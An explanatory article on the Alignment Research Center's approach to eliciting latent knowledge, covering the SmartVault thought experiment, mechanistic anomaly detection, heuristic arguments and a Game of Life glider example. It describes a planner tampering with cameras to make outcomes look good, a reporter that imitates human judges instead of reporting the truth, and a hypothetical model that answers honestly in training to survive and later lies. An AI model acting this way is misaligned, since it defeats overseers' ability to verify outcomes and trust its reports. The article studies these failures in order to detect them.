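# Telling a Real Diamond from a Tampered Camera by Explaining a Model's Predictions

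## The vault, the cameras and the model that predicts them

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of getting an AI model to report what it knows when people cannot check the answer from their own observations. "Latent" means hidden from whoever is asking. ELK is part of AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what their developers intend. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a group that works mostly on theory, gave the problem its present form. One approach to ELK looks for an explanation of the model's predictions in cases that people trust, then checks whether the same explanation holds for a new prediction, all without asking the model any questions.

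The standard example comes from *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), which describes an imaginary building, the SmartVault, that holds a diamond. The building has a vast number of sensors and actuators (the parts that a computer can operate), and the right combination of actions would stop even a very sophisticated robbery. The owner can watch the room through a camera but does not know how to work the actuators, so an AI system works them.

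The system is built around a predictor, which uses what the camera has shown so far to predict what it will show after the vault carries out a given sequence of actions. People judge how good the predicted videos look, and a second model learns to imitate their judgments. A planner then searches through many action sequences and executes the one whose predicted video scores best. This approach is attractive because people need to understand only the outcome, not the actions, which may be far too complicated for anyone to follow. Anyone can look at a video and see whether there is a diamond on the pedestal.

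Given observations o and actions a, the predictor outputs a video P(o, a), and J is the score that the human judges would give a video. The planner picks the a that maximises J(P(o, a)), so a plan's score depends on the predicted video and not directly on whether the diamond is safe. Suppose one plan traps the thief, while another feeds the camera a recording of the diamond as the thief leaves with it. If the two predicted videos are the same, the plans get the same score, and the judges can't tell them apart by looking at the video more closely. The second plan is an example of sensor tampering, which makes the sensors show a good outcome without bringing that outcome about. This can happen even if nobody builds in a wish to deceive, because the planner's search will tend to find tampering if it is easier to find than a real defence.

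Christiano and colleagues think it sensible to install many independent sensors, but they do not want to rely on them. A sufficiently sophisticated plan might defeat them all, and an owner who must keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from the security system itself is in an unstable position. The Alignment Research Center's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* considers cleverer uses of sensors. The owner might hide some sensors, never ask the model to predict them, and show their readings only to the human judges. A capable model may still work out that the sensors exist and what they will show. The owner might also ask the model to predict the readings of sensors that nobody has installed. But if the AI system searches for sensors and tampers with each one it finds, it would have tampered with those too had they been installed, so a faked reading may be the correct prediction.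 In the most extreme case, tiny machines replace everything in the room and counterfeit the result of almost any experiment, including the sound and the yolk of a cracked egg. ARC offers these only as things that could happen, with no estimate of how likely they are, and extra sensors would presumably catch many cruder attempts. Still, these cases show that even a large number of good images may not establish where the diamond is.

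### Asking the model

The missing information seems to be inside the predictor. Once someone has hacked the camera, its images no longer depend on what is in the room, so a predictor that still predicts them correctly must represent the hack in some form. Christiano and colleagues say that such a predictor "knows" about the tampering, and they point out that this fact is mundane. People understand what it means for a camera to show something other than the room in front of it. The natural next step is therefore to ask the predictor whether the camera has been hacked.

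A second output, called the reporter, lets people ask the predictor questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" The reporter shares the internal computation that the predictor uses to work out what is going on, and turns the result into answers. People can train it on scenes where they are confident of the answer, such as those where a weak AI runs the vault and tampers only in obvious ways. They hope it will then also answer honestly about scenes where no human can tell what happened.

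They may not carry over, as a simplified example shows. Suppose the predictor uses a Bayes net, a network of variables with arrows showing which depend on which and probabilities describing each dependence. It has one variable for every position in space, recording what is there. The human viewer reasons with a coarser Bayes net, which has a variable for the diamond's location with values like "inside the vault", "in a robber's pack" and "out of the country". Training could then produce either of two reporters.

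The direct translator maps the predictor's variables onto the human's. It finds the position that holds the diamond and looks up which human category that position falls under. The human simulator discards everything except the video and the actions, works out what a person who saw them would conclude, and outputs that conclusion. If a robber carries off the diamond in plain view, both reporters answer that it is gone. If a robber steals the diamond and hacks the camera in a way no viewer could detect, the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone and the human simulator answers that it is safe.

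The training scenes are all easy, so the two reporters give the same answers on them and get the same loss (the error score that training tries to reduce). We can't tell which one training would find. If the people who label the scenes ever make a mistake, the human simulator copies it and gets a lower loss than the other reporter. A planner that relied on a human simulator could still choose any tampering good enough to fool a person.

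Harder training scenes help only to a limited extent. To create one, a person could operate the vault, try to fool other viewers, and then label the scene using what they know about the attack. Suppose humans could think of a hundred software vulnerabilities in the camera, and the operator exploits one that a viewer doesn't think of. A reporter that imitates this viewer will get the scene wrong, as intended. But a reporter that imitates a more thorough viewer, one who checks all hundred vulnerabilities, will get the scene right, and it will still miss an attack that exploits a fact about transistors that no human knows. Christiano and colleagues find a similar gap when AI assistants help the viewers.

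In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) later proved theorems about this worry. They draw the AI system, its surroundings and its developers as a causal diagram in which the developers' feedback can depend only on things the developers observe. They call the bad reporter an "evaluation simulator", because the process that marks the answers need not be a human. One theorem shows that if the feedback contains learnable mistakes, every model that performs optimally across all conditions is an evaluation simulator. Another shows that if the feedback is flawless throughout training but goes wrong somewhere outside it, a training method that is indifferent between equally capable models *may* still produce the evaluation simulator.

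The theorem doesn't establish how often that would happen. It covers only "indifferent" training, which responds only to what a model does. It would not cover a method that examined how models arrive at their answers and preferred one model to another on that basis.

### Asking why the diamond appears

An appendix to the 2021 report already contains the beginnings of such a method. Christiano and colleagues suggest that what people care about is the causal history behind a good-looking image. In the expected history, the thing on camera is there and the sensors work as they always have. In the alternatives, the data may not come from the camera at all, or the camera may be pointing at a moving picture. These can produce the same image, but only because someone deliberately made it match. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has since dropped most of the approaches in that report, according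 to its *A bird's eye view of ARC's research* (2024). But ARC kept its interest in reasons, and *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, which it published in late 2022, gives the plainest account of that interest.

The account begins with a set of trusted cases, the reference distribution, in which the diamond appears to stay in the vault and really does. On these cases the predictor's output has a very specific regularity. An image of a diamond is a complicated arrangement of millions of pixels, yet the views from different cameras all fit a single object, and that object keeps its position and look from one moment to the next. This regularity needs an explanation, and ARC uses the term "normal reason" for the explanation of how the predictor produces it on the trusted cases. When the predictor forecasts a safe-looking diamond in a new case, one asks whether the diamond appears for the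 normal reason or for a different one.

The explanation-based criterion counts a predicted image as evidence of a safe diamond only if the predictor produces it in the same way it produced such images in the trusted cases. The criterion can also be stated as the claim that a predictor knows the diamond will stay when something inside it that represents the diamond's staying helps explain its prediction. "Explanation-based criterion" is a descriptive label, not ARC's own term.

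Unlike the reporter approach, this one doesn't train a model to reproduce human answers, so training can't produce a human simulator. People are involved earlier, when they choose the trusted cases and vouch that the diamond was safe in them. Someone also has to find the explanation, which may well be the harder job.

### Two kinds of explanation

One explanation for why the predictor outputs an image of a diamond is that it was trained to match reality, and in reality cameras in a vault with a diamond show a diamond. ARC calls this the teleological explanation because it refers to the purpose of the training. The mechanistic explanation leaves out the training and shows how the predictor's weights (the numbers that determine what a neural network computes) turn inputs of this kind into this pattern of output.

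The criterion has to use the mechanistic explanation, because the teleological one fits an honest image and a faked image equally well. Suppose someone is going to hack the camera, and the predictor correctly forecasts a diamond on screen. The teleological explanation is that training pushed the predictor to match what cameras show, and this camera will show a diamond. The same explanation would apply if the diamond were still on its pedestal. Inside the network, the two forecasts may come about quite differently, one through a representation of a stable object and the other through a representation of the hack.

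There is also reason to think that a mechanistic explanation should exist, because the weights "screen off" the training process, in the words of the Alignment Research Center's 2022 post. Once the weights are fixed, how they got their values makes no further difference to the network's outputs, so it should be possible to explain any given behaviour without referring to training.

A mechanistic explanation is specific to one predictor. A very simple predictor might represent objects, including the diamond, as basic units whose properties stay the same over time. A more complex one might contain a detailed model of physics, in which the diamond is a stable pattern of atoms and its steady appearance on camera follows, through many steps, from how light reflects off them. Both could have learned from the same videos and forecast the same images, yet their normal reasons would differ, so nobody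 can write the normal reason down beforehand from what people know about diamonds. For the second predictor, ARC does not expect a proof that the weights give rise to stable objects, and it looks for an explanation in some weaker sense.

No one has settled what that weaker sense is. The 2022 post concedes that ARC had no adequate notion of "explanation" and presents itself largely as an argument for looking for one. Little had changed by 2026. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, an ARC researcher lists detecting outputs that look good for the wrong reasons as an optional part of the agenda that has mostly been set aside, and adds that nobody has turned the hope into a mathematically well-defined conjecture. ARC's returning executive director is more positive in *Returning to ARC* (2026), and still expects that explanations of observed regularities would help developers define training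 objectives in terms of the causes of those regularities. The same post gives less than even odds that such explanations are tractable to find, and cites that doubt as the reason ARC has spent little time on the idea recently.

ARC's texts also mostly avoid defining "knowledge." Christiano and colleagues offer no formal definition. They use cases so clear that nobody would dispute what the model knows, and they leave the verdict to human judgment. One of the informal signs they list is close to the explanation-based criterion: some feature of the model's computation reliably tracks the fact, and the model achieves a lower loss because of this. Friedl and colleagues, noting that philosophers have no universally accepted theory of knowledge, represent a model's beliefs as a causal model of the world. The 2022 post mostly refers to normal reasons instead, which avoids the question of whether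 a network has beliefs.

That convenience has a drawback, because "normal" only means normal for the trusted cases. The method also compares one computation in the predictor with another, without checking the vault itself. If the predictor wrongly forecasts a safe diamond through its usual computation on a day when a thief will get in, the forecast still passes.

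## How an explanation of past predictions becomes a test for new ones

To compare a new forecast with the trusted ones, someone chooses a regularity in the predictor's output, finds the normal reason for it, written π, and checks whether π captures a new forecast that shows the same regularity. π captures the new forecast if the steps that π relies on also occur in the new case.

The Alignment Research Center's 2022 post also puts the question in a form that has nothing to do with vaults. Let f be a function that takes an input x and returns a number. It combines an AI model with some property of the model's output, for instance how strongly the model predicts that the diamond will appear safe. Over a set D of trusted inputs, f(x) varies around its mean, E[f]. Given a new input x*, the question is how much of the deviation

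f(x*) − E[f]

comes from the reasons that make f vary on D, and how much comes from new ones.

As a made-up example, suppose f runs from 0 to 10 and averages 6 on the trusted inputs, where it rises and falls with how strong the model expects the vault's door to be. A new plan scores 9. If all three extra points come from the model expecting the plan to strengthen the door, the usual reasons account for the whole deviation. If the door contributes one point and a forged recording contributes two, the usual reasons account for a third of it. This is easy to calculate because the contributions add up. In a real network they interact, so ARC is looking for what it calls "a nonlinear form of attribution."

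The same question arises for a language model. Suppose a model writes that one event happened at 12:03 pm and a second at 12:04 pm. It could write the same text whether it represents the events as a minute apart or represents the second as scheduled for almost exactly 24 hours after the first. If it represents the events as a minute apart in every trusted case, the test should flag a case where it represents them as a day apart.

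ARC hopes that an account of why a model's answers vary could distinguish honest answers from deliberately wrong ones. A list of the network's active parts would not be enough, because both kinds of answer can draw on the same internal model of the world. ARC's post describes a hypothetical model that predicts videos accurately during training because it concludes that it must do so to survive, and later gives deliberately wrong answers. On the trusted inputs, its answers vary because its beliefs about the videos vary, while its decision to answer honestly stays fixed. Later, its answers vary with its strategy.

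ARC calls the general problem mechanistic anomaly detection. Ordinary anomaly detection looks for inputs that are unlike earlier ones, whereas mechanistic anomaly detection looks for inputs that the model handles in an unusual way. A vault with freshly painted walls may look like nothing in the trusted set, yet the predictor may track the diamond exactly as before. Conversely, the predictor may represent a hacked camera on an evening that looks ordinary. *MAD Agenda*, an undated proposal for research on the problem, warns against confusing the two tasks.

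### Two sensors and a travelling pattern

The procedure is easier to follow in a small artificial world. Paul Christiano, who co-wrote the 2021 report, uses the Game of Life as an example in *Finding gliders in the game of life* (paulfchristiano, 2022). The game takes place on an endless grid of cells, each either alive or dead, that all update together at every timestep. A live cell stays alive if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes to life if exactly three are. Some patterns move under these rules, such as the glider, which has five live cells. After four timesteps in empty space, the same shape reappears one square to the right and one square down.

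Suppose scientists who know none of this have two sensors, A and B, 25 cells apart on a diagonal. At every timestep, each sensor reports whether its cell is alive, and each fires on 0.1% of timesteps. If the sensors were independent, B would fire exactly 100 timesteps after A on 0.1% × 0.1%, or 0.0001%, of timesteps. The scientists see this "A-B pattern" on 0.01% of timesteps, a hundred times as often, so about one in ten firings of A has a matching firing of B. They guess that some object travels from A to B and call it a glider, though they don't know what it consists of.

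The scientists then train a model on a long record of sensor readings. The model turns a random string of bits into two plausible streams of readings. In the example, it fills a large grid at random with 10% of the cells alive, runs the game for 1,000 timesteps and outputs what the two sensors would report. The model reproduces the surprising frequency of A-B patterns, so the scientists expect gliders to correspond to something inside it. They can now study this regularity by examining the model's computation.

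The simplest way to analyse that computation is to pretend that every cell is independent of every other. If each cell is alive with probability p, the rules give the probability p′ that a cell is alive one timestep later:

p′ = 56p³(1 − p)⁵ + 28p³(1 − p)⁶

There are 56 ways to pick three live neighbours out of eight, and 28 ways to pick two. Starting from 10%, the formula gives 4.8%, which Christiano rounds to 5%. The figure is correct because the cells are independent at the start.

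The cells don't stay independent, because adjacent cells depend on many of the same cells from the timestep before. Live cells therefore come in clumps. Applying the formula again as if the cells were independent gives an estimate of about 0.75% after the second timestep, which is much too low, and about 0.003% after the third. The estimate falls this quickly because the formula is close to 84p³ for small p. In a real run, some clumps settle into stable shapes, known as ash, and stay for good. Christiano leaves these errors in because they don't affect the point of the example. The important failure is that this naive argument also treats A and B as independent, so it estimates the rate of A-B patterns as the product of the two sensors' own rates and leaves the hundredfold excess unexplained.

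A better argument describes a series of events that would produce the pattern. The random starting grid has a probability of about 0.004% per cell of containing the five live cells of a glider. If a glider appears, the cells in its path are fairly likely to be empty, since the naive argument predicts a nearly empty grid. Under the rules, a glider that lies on the right diagonal and meets nothing must move one cell every four timesteps, so it reaches B exactly 100 timesteps after A.

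Christiano doesn't show how he got 0.004%, but a simple calculation gives the same figure. A glider cycles through four shapes, each with five live cells, and the probability that any given five cells are all alive at the start is 0.1⁵. Four times 0.1⁵ is 0.00004, or 0.004%. This counts only the cells that must be alive. If the other four cells in the glider's three-by-three block also had to be dead, the figure would fall to about 0.0026%.

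He then takes 0.004% as the rate of A-B patterns per timestep, which is rough because one glider can set off the same sensor on more than one timestep. The estimate also leaves out gliders that form later in the run, which makes it too low, and underestimates how much ash is in the way, which makes it too high. Christiano calls the result "still not very good." Even so, accounting for just one kind of object, the glider, makes the estimate forty times the one that assumes independence and brings it within a factor of three of the observed 0.01%.

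### From the argument to a detector

The glider argument explains why A-B patterns are common in general, but it relies on two conditions, "a glider appears" and "nothing gets in its way", that are each either true or false of any particular run. So when the model produces a new A-B pattern, the scientists can check that run's internal grid to see whether the five cells of a glider were there at the start, in the right place and heading in the right direction, and whether the cells along its path were empty as it passed. They attribute the pattern to a glider if both conditions hold, and otherwise to coincidence or some other cause.

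In the formula, let f be 1 on a timestep that completes an A-B pattern and 0 otherwise. Its mean is 0.0001, so on a new timestep with the pattern, the deviation from the mean is 0.9999, nearly all of f. The detector attributes either all of that deviation to the glider argument or none of it. A messier model would presumably require attributing part of it.

Two A-B patterns can look identical in the sensor readings even though a glider caused only one of them, so comparing new readings with old ones can't distinguish the two cases. This check can distinguish them because it uses the model's internal grid, but only if the model computes something that corresponds to gliders.

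The scientists must also choose carefully which regularity to explain. Chance alone would produce about one in every hundred A-B patterns, so an explanation of their total frequency would have to include "both sensors fired by coincidence" among its reasons, and it would then cover coincidences as well as gliders. If the scientists instead explain the correlation, meaning the excess over chance, coincidence is no longer one of the reasons. They may also have noticed that A-B patterns are more frequent when the surrounding area is quiet, and they can require the argument to explain that too. Rarer causes, such as an expanding pattern called an acorn, may still explain a small part of the correlation, so the full method needs a tolerance. A glider from an unusual source, such as a glider gun, raises a separate difficulty.

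With a detector like this, a planner could aim for something better than good-looking readings. In its 2022 post, the Alignment Research Center proposes a version in which an agent can insert gliders at the edge of a 100 by 100 grid, with the two sensors 50 cells apart along the diagonal. The agent could produce the right readings by sending two gliders with matching timing. With the detector, it could instead look for actions that clear the debris between the sensors and then send a single glider from one to the other. Similarly, the planner in the vault can either make the diamond falsely appear safe or actually defend it.

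In the glider case, a person could read the argument, work out that a glider is a pattern of five cells, and write the detector by hand. Christiano does not want to depend on that, because it may not work for a network with trillions of parameters. He wants a procedure that takes in the explanation and the new case and returns a verdict automatically. In the comments on the post, Ramana Kumar asked whether the scientists ever need to know how the Game of Life works. Christiano answered that they know how their model works and could follow the argument through its internals if they wanted to, but the method doesn't require them to. They would be roughly like someone who can track how activations evolve through a neural network without knowing what those activations correspond to in the world.

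### Finding an explanation with enough detail

A true explanation can be too general to distinguish one cause from another. "B fired because its cell was alive" applies to every firing of B. Similarly, in the vault, an explanation that covered only the network's last layers, which draw the picture, might apply equally well to a real diamond and to a hacked camera, since both forecasts end in the same picture.

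Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* (late 2022) uses a different example, a model that often predicts a smiling human face will appear on camera. The explanation must be specific enough to distinguish predictions where the model represents a person in front of the lens and works out how light reflects off them from predictions where it represents someone making the camera show a picture of a face. In a deliberately oversimplified version, the post supposes that one neuron represents the model's belief that a person is there. Researchers could check that the neuron tends to fire when a person would be in front of the camera, and that the model then predicts a face. An explanation based on this neuron would not cover the tampered case, because the model would predict a face without the neuron firing.

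ARC does not expect to find such a neuron. The belief might instead correspond to a direction in the space of activations, or to some complicated nonlinear function of them. The post claims that the difficulty is the same in each case, because once someone has found whatever represents the person, the rest of the explanation should be comparatively easy. The plan therefore depends on much the same progress as interpretability, the field that studies what goes on inside neural networks. ARC's explanations don't have to be short or make sense to a human reader, but they may have to meet a formal standard that interpretability researchers don't usually set themselves, so it is hard to know in advance which goal is more ambitious.

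Finding the glider argument could take a lot of computation. An explanation can be bigger than the model it explains. The rules of the Game of Life fit into perhaps 200 bits, but a correlation in its output might depend on a particular pattern of 250 cells. So for a model such as GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, we can't assume that searching for an explanation of a similar size alongside training would be enough. Gliders can still be found, because they cause a noticeable correlation only when the grid is large enough for them to appear often by chance. Someone who uses as much computation to search random patches as the model uses to simulate them should therefore find gliders at about the same rate as they appear in the simulation.

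The Alignment Research Center generalizes from this to conjecture that finding an explanation is no harder than finding and running the model. It based the conjecture on the fact that nobody there had yet found a clear counterexample, and it called this step the main technical risk in the plan. Defining an explanation precisely and checking whether it applies to a given case seemed more tractable, and the Center expected significant progress on both within six months.

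### What ARC means by an explanation

That forecast now looks optimistic. The candidate definition in 2022 was the heuristic argument, which presumes that things are independent and revises the estimate when someone points out a connection. Mathematicians reason about prime numbers in this way. A number near n is prime with probability about 1/ln n. If n and n + 2 behave independently, both are prime with probability about 1/(ln n)², and summing this over all n predicts infinitely many such pairs. The same reasoning wrongly predicts infinitely many prime pairs of the form n and n + 1. The only such pair is 2 and 3, because one of the two numbers is always even. Pointing this out corrects the estimate, much as pointing out the glider does.

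Unlike a proof, a heuristic argument can be overturned by new considerations, and it has no agreed formal rules. ARC's 2022 paper *Formalizing the presumption of independence* set out the task of developing such rules. The podcast host Filan (2023), introducing an interview with Mark Xu, who co-wrote the 2021 report, describes the hope that this would allow a mathematical definition of "mechanistic anomalies". ARC also thought that causal scrubbing, another group's method, might serve this purpose. It tests a proposed explanation of a network by swapping in activations from other inputs wherever the explanation implies that this should make no difference.

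ARC pictured an estimator G(Q | π), which takes a quantity Q and an argument π and returns a best guess. In the Game of Life, Q would be the rate of A-B patterns, and the guess is 0.0001% without the glider argument and 0.004% with it. By 2026 Christiano was describing a family of estimators, G_m(Q | π), where m is the amount of computation allowed. π can be empty if Q concerns something random, such as an untrained network, but for a trained network π has to supply the structure that training put there. For a network with a trillion parameters, Christiano hopes for a single π of roughly a trillion parameters that would help answer typical questions about it. A very specific question might need some extra advice, and unimportant details would take more computing time without making π longer.

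This changes the order of the original procedure. In 2022 one chose a regularity and then looked for its explanation. In the newer picture, π grows alongside the network during training and explains the network as a whole, and the stable diamond is one of many things it can be used to examine. Nobody has to decide beforehand which behaviours deserve an explanation, but explaining nearly everything the network has learned is a much larger job than explaining one pattern in its output.

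Most of ARC's concrete results concern the random case. Neyman, Lecomte and colleagues (2025), in *Competing with sampling*, credit ARC's progress that year to the narrower goal of beating random sampling at estimating what a network outputs. Sampling means running the network on many random inputs and averaging the results. Hilton (2026), in *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, reported in May that ARC could estimate the average output of a simple kind of network with random weights without running it, and that for wide networks the estimates were more accurate than sampling. The method works out statistics of the first layer's activations, uses them to work out those of the second, and so on through the network. It is a more careful version of the naive Game of Life argument, which carries forward only the average density of live cells. Hilton compares the result to part of the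 base case in a proof by induction. Handling trained networks would be the inductive step, which ARC expects to be much harder.

ARC calls these estimates "mechanistic" but hasn't clearly defined the word. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, from June 2026, the ARC researcher Mike Winer gives the working rule that one should never assume behaviour you haven't seen resembles behaviour you have. Suppose every whole number up to 2³⁰ scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number, and we want the average score. We check 100 of the numbers, and their scores add up to 10. Sampling divides 10 by 100 and estimates 0.1, which assumes that the other billion numbers are like these. A mechanistic estimate can start from zero, presuming that the two scores are equally common and that the numbers' scores are unrelated to one another, and use each checked score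 only for the number it belongs to. It divides 10 by 2³⁰, so it stays very close to zero. By the same rule, a thousand trusted videos with real diamonds would not by themselves justify confidence that the next video shows one too.

These estimators return averages, but the vault's owner wants to judge a single forecast. This is easy in the Game of Life, because the argument contains two conditions that anyone can check in a particular run. Christiano wrote in 2022 that it was "not obvious" whether one can always say how much of a single instance a heuristic argument captures, but he thought it could at least be done for the layer-by-layer method.

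Winer's post suggests that this part has not progressed much since. He writes that the idea is mostly on hold and still lacks a well-defined conjecture. He can't begin to explain how mechanistic anomaly detection would work, and he doesn't get the sense that anyone else at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) can either. He speaks for himself and not for ARC, and says many of his colleagues remain optimistic. In mid-November his post was still the newest on ARC's blog. *MAD Agenda* is at least one attempt to fill the gap he describes, as it aims to propose mathematical conjectures whose proof or refutation would count as progress.

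Christiano returned to ARC as executive director in August 2026. *Returning to ARC* describes a plan to find mechanistic explanations of how powerful networks behave in training, use them to predict how the networks will behave elsewhere, and build better training objectives from those predictions. The test for the vault is an offshoot of that plan.

The plan assumes that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, and that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the phenomenon. Christiano considers the first assumption very likely, since mathematicians and physicists have nearly always come to understand surprising results eventually. He gives the second less than even odds. As an example of how far off success is today, he notes that we can measure how often OpenAI's GPT-5.6 solves randomly generated simple mathematics problems, but nobody can predict that rate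 by analysing how the model works. The AI company Anthropic has turned its interpretability team away from a long-standing effort to understand networks fully and toward work that may help safety within about 18 months, as Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update*.

Christiano gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. Those goals include automatically and efficiently finding explanations of models trained on real-world data. He adds that the bet is specific enough to be proved wrong, and that if it is going to fail, ARC has a significant chance of knowing within 6 to 12 months of his return.

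## Fakes, replicas, coincidences and hacked cameras

Nobody can yet run this test on a large network, but we can work out by hand what it should conclude about a particular trick. The Alignment Research Center does this in its 2022 post, using a predictor that models the vault in physical detail. In this model, the diamond looks the same from frame to frame because its atoms keep the same arrangement, light reflects off them the same way each time, and the camera records that light. A trick fails the test if one of these steps is missing from the predictor's model of the new case. The post's verdicts are informal judgments reached without running an algorithm.

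### From a hacked camera to a perfect copy

A thief who feeds the camera a recording breaks the last step, because the camera's output no longer depends on light from the pedestal. Christiano and colleagues had already listed several tricks in 2021 for the case that concerns them most, in which cameras show people who look safe and well. In some of these the camera works properly, but the people on screen may be automata built to look human, actors trained to look happy, or the original people with tiny computers controlling some of their neurons.

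A robber can also hide a theft without tampering with the vault's camera. In the Alignment Research Center's example, a robber takes the diamond and puts a fake in its place between two frames of video. The camera still works, and it records light from a solid, motionless object. But no single arrangement of atoms stayed there from one frame to the next. The frames match only because the robber noted how the diamond looked and made an object that reflects light in nearly the same way.

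This verdict depends on which regularity the owner chose to explain. Here the regularity includes the diamond looking the same over time, as well as the cameras agreeing. The fake fails because the diamond usually looks the same over time by staying put. If the owner had explained only why several cameras agree at a single moment, the fake would pass, because cameras usually agree when they all view the same object, and they all view the fake.

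ARC's post proposes a small artificial world for testing cases like this. A grid contains walls, rocks of various weights and colours, and a diamond on a pressure plate. Two cameras report the colour of whatever is in front of them, and the plate reports the weight of whatever is on it. A robot has 200 timesteps to push things around before a robber wakes up and tries to push the diamond off the edge. The sensors give good readings if the robot's plan traps the robber, but they can also give good readings if diamond-coloured objects are in front of the cameras and something as heavy as the diamond is on the plate. ARC expected that ordinary training on labelled examples could separate the two cases in a world this simple. Separating them by explanation would be harder, but a method that managed it would be more likely to carry over to difficult cases.

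A replica that is exact down to the position of each atom is a harder case, because the atoms are arranged as before and reflect light into the camera in the same way. ARC still concludes that the normal reason fails. The arrangement normally lasts because the atoms in a diamond sit in a deep potential well, which means that pushing them out of place takes far more energy than the small disturbances they usually meet can supply. The swap is an enormous disturbance, and the arrangement survives it only because someone engineered the replacement to match. The explanation therefore has to include why the diamond is stable, because the replica would pass if the explanation included only the fact that the arrangement is the same at both times.

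Christiano and colleagues reasoned similarly about furniture in their 2021 report. Someone might remove a chair at 7:05 and substitute one chosen to look identical, or replace the chair one tiny piece at a time between 7:05 and 7:06. People may disagree about whether the chair replaced piece by piece is still the same chair, but in either case it would be clearly wrong to say that the chair looks the same because nothing has happened to it. An old ship whose owners have gradually replaced every plank looks the same because people tend to choose similar parts when they repair ships. Christiano and colleagues care much more about which of these explanations is true than about whether it is the same ship. They are also not very concerned about some borderline thefts, such as swapping a diamond's atoms for new carbon atoms over many years, which they don't consider a central example of robbery.

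### Good readings by coincidence

In the Game of Life, two gliders with matching timing can trigger sensors A and B just as a single glider travelling from A to B would. Each sensor fires for the ordinary reason that a glider passed over it, so a check on either sensor alone would find nothing wrong, even though neither glider travelled from A to B.

Christiano reaches the same verdict on a glider that passes A and runs into debris just as a new glider forms nearby and heads for B. He is less sure about a glider that hits one piece of debris, starts to fall apart, and then hits a second piece that puts it back together. It probably doesn't count as a glider for the test, because an argument about lucky double crashes is separate from the argument that the glider meets no debris. The verdict would change if such recoveries had caused a large enough share of the correlation in the trusted cases,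 so what counts as normal depends partly on frequency.

Mark Xu describes a version with a diamond in his interview with Filan. A camera reports whether something looks like a diamond, and a scale reports whether something weighs as much as one. A diamond is present in half of the trusted cases, so each sensor reports one half of the time. If the sensors were independent, both would report a diamond in 25% of cases, but they do in 50%, because the diamond sets off both. Suppose an action manipulates the noise in each sensor so that both report a diamond that isn't there. In the trusted cases, noise occasionally caused a false reading in either sensor but almost never in both at once, so an explanation of why the sensors agree can leave out the possibility of noise affecting both.

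A coincidence can be deliberate, and people can recognise one without a correct theory of the normal cause. Christiano and colleagues imagine an AI that knows about viruses, working for people who believe that bad air, or miasma, causes flu. If ten guests fall ill after a party, the AI should tell them that miasma was present, because a real cause produces the pattern they attribute to miasma. If a bioterrorist instead looked up the guest list and poisoned everyone on it, the same ten people would be ill, but the AI should not blame miasma.

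### Strawberries

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky has used the example of getting a very capable AI to put a strawberry on a plate. Christiano uses it too because it raises the question of what makes something a real strawberry. The regularity here is that observations of the shape, red colour, green stem, seeds and flavour go together. Christiano imagines a model that starts from a probability distribution over states of the world and applies detailed physics to them. The observations go together in this model because its starting states contain many objects with all the properties of a strawberry, as well as seeds whose genes produce more of them, and because those properties usually last and cause the observations, as when pigment reflects red light.

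An object on the plate counts as a strawberry if every argument that explains 99.9999% of this correlation in the trusted cases also covers the new case. One such argument that doesn't cover the new case is enough to reject the object.

Suppose a laboratory in New Jersey makes an imitation strawberry with exactly the right look and taste. It doesn't qualify as a strawberry because a strawberry's physical properties don't produce the observations. One can explain nearly all of the correlation without mentioning that people sometimes make imitations, but only if the observations are demanding enough that very few fakes pass for strawberries in the trusted cases. If the trusted cases included many good fakes, the explanation would have to cover them too.

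An atomic replica has the right physical properties, but they occur together because of a copying machine. Christiano also rejects a berry from a plant grown from a synthetic copy of a strawberry's genome. The genes work in the usual biological way, but they are together in one plant because a laboratory read a sequence and wrote it out again. Most people would presumably call that berry a strawberry, so this verdict shows how strict the test can be.

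A strawberry passes the test if a robot picked it from a field. Its properties came from an ordinary plant and lasted because nothing destroyed them on the way. Any explanation of the trusted cases has to cover how strawberries travel without damage, and that part should apply to this one too. If no robot had ever picked a strawberry before, whether it passed would depend on a further technique for honest outcomes that come about in new ways.

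If the robot's strawberry gets smashed in transit and someone carefully rebuilds it, it does not count as a strawberry. It came from the right plant, but it has its present properties because someone rebuilt it, not because it stayed intact. Christiano has a reservation about this result, because ideally the rebuilt fruit would count as a strawberry exactly when the smashed one would have. People can decide that when they choose which observations define a strawberry.

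| Case | Step of the normal reason that fails | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Recording fed to the camera | The camera records light from the pedestal | Not the normal reason |
| Fake swapped in between two frames | The diamond's atoms keep their arrangement | Not the normal reason |
| Replica exact to the atom | The arrangement lasts because disturbances are small | Not the normal reason |
| Noise in both camera and scale | One diamond causes both readings | Not the normal reason |
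| Two gliders that mimic one | A single glider travels from A to B | Not a glider |
| Laboratory imitation of a strawberry | The physical properties of a strawberry produce its look and taste | Not a strawberry |
| Berry grown from a synthetic genome | The genes occur together through ordinary descent | Not a strawberry |
| Strawberry smashed and rebuilt | The properties last because the fruit stays intact | Not a strawberry, with a reservation |
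| Strawberry picked by a robot | None | Strawberry |

### The same object with a different history

A picked strawberry passes the criterion and its atomic replica fails, even though the two could be identical, so that no microscope or taste test could tell them apart. The criterion depends on how the observation came about, and what is now in front of the camera matters only as part of that history.

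Christiano and colleagues apply the same idea to a conversation. Alice asks Bob for the capital of France, and he answers "Paris." Normally he says this because he knows the answer and is inclined to be honest. But if someone had replaced the relevant part of Bob's brain with a tiny machine that computes the answer and makes him say it, it would be wrong to say that he answered because he learned it in school. Christiano and colleagues don't require an explanation to reveal every hidden oddity, however. If Alice asks Bob for a random number and a machine in his brain tips him towards 7, they would accept "randomness" as the explanation. People had no better explanation for such choices to begin with, so the machine doesn't falsify anything they believed.

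In all the deliberate deceptions, someone also had to aim for the match. A copying machine could reproduce some parts of a strawberry and leave out others, but a diamond left alone looks the same tomorrow as today without anyone trying to make it so. In practice, a thief who can make a perfect replica can also make one that differs wherever the owner won't look.

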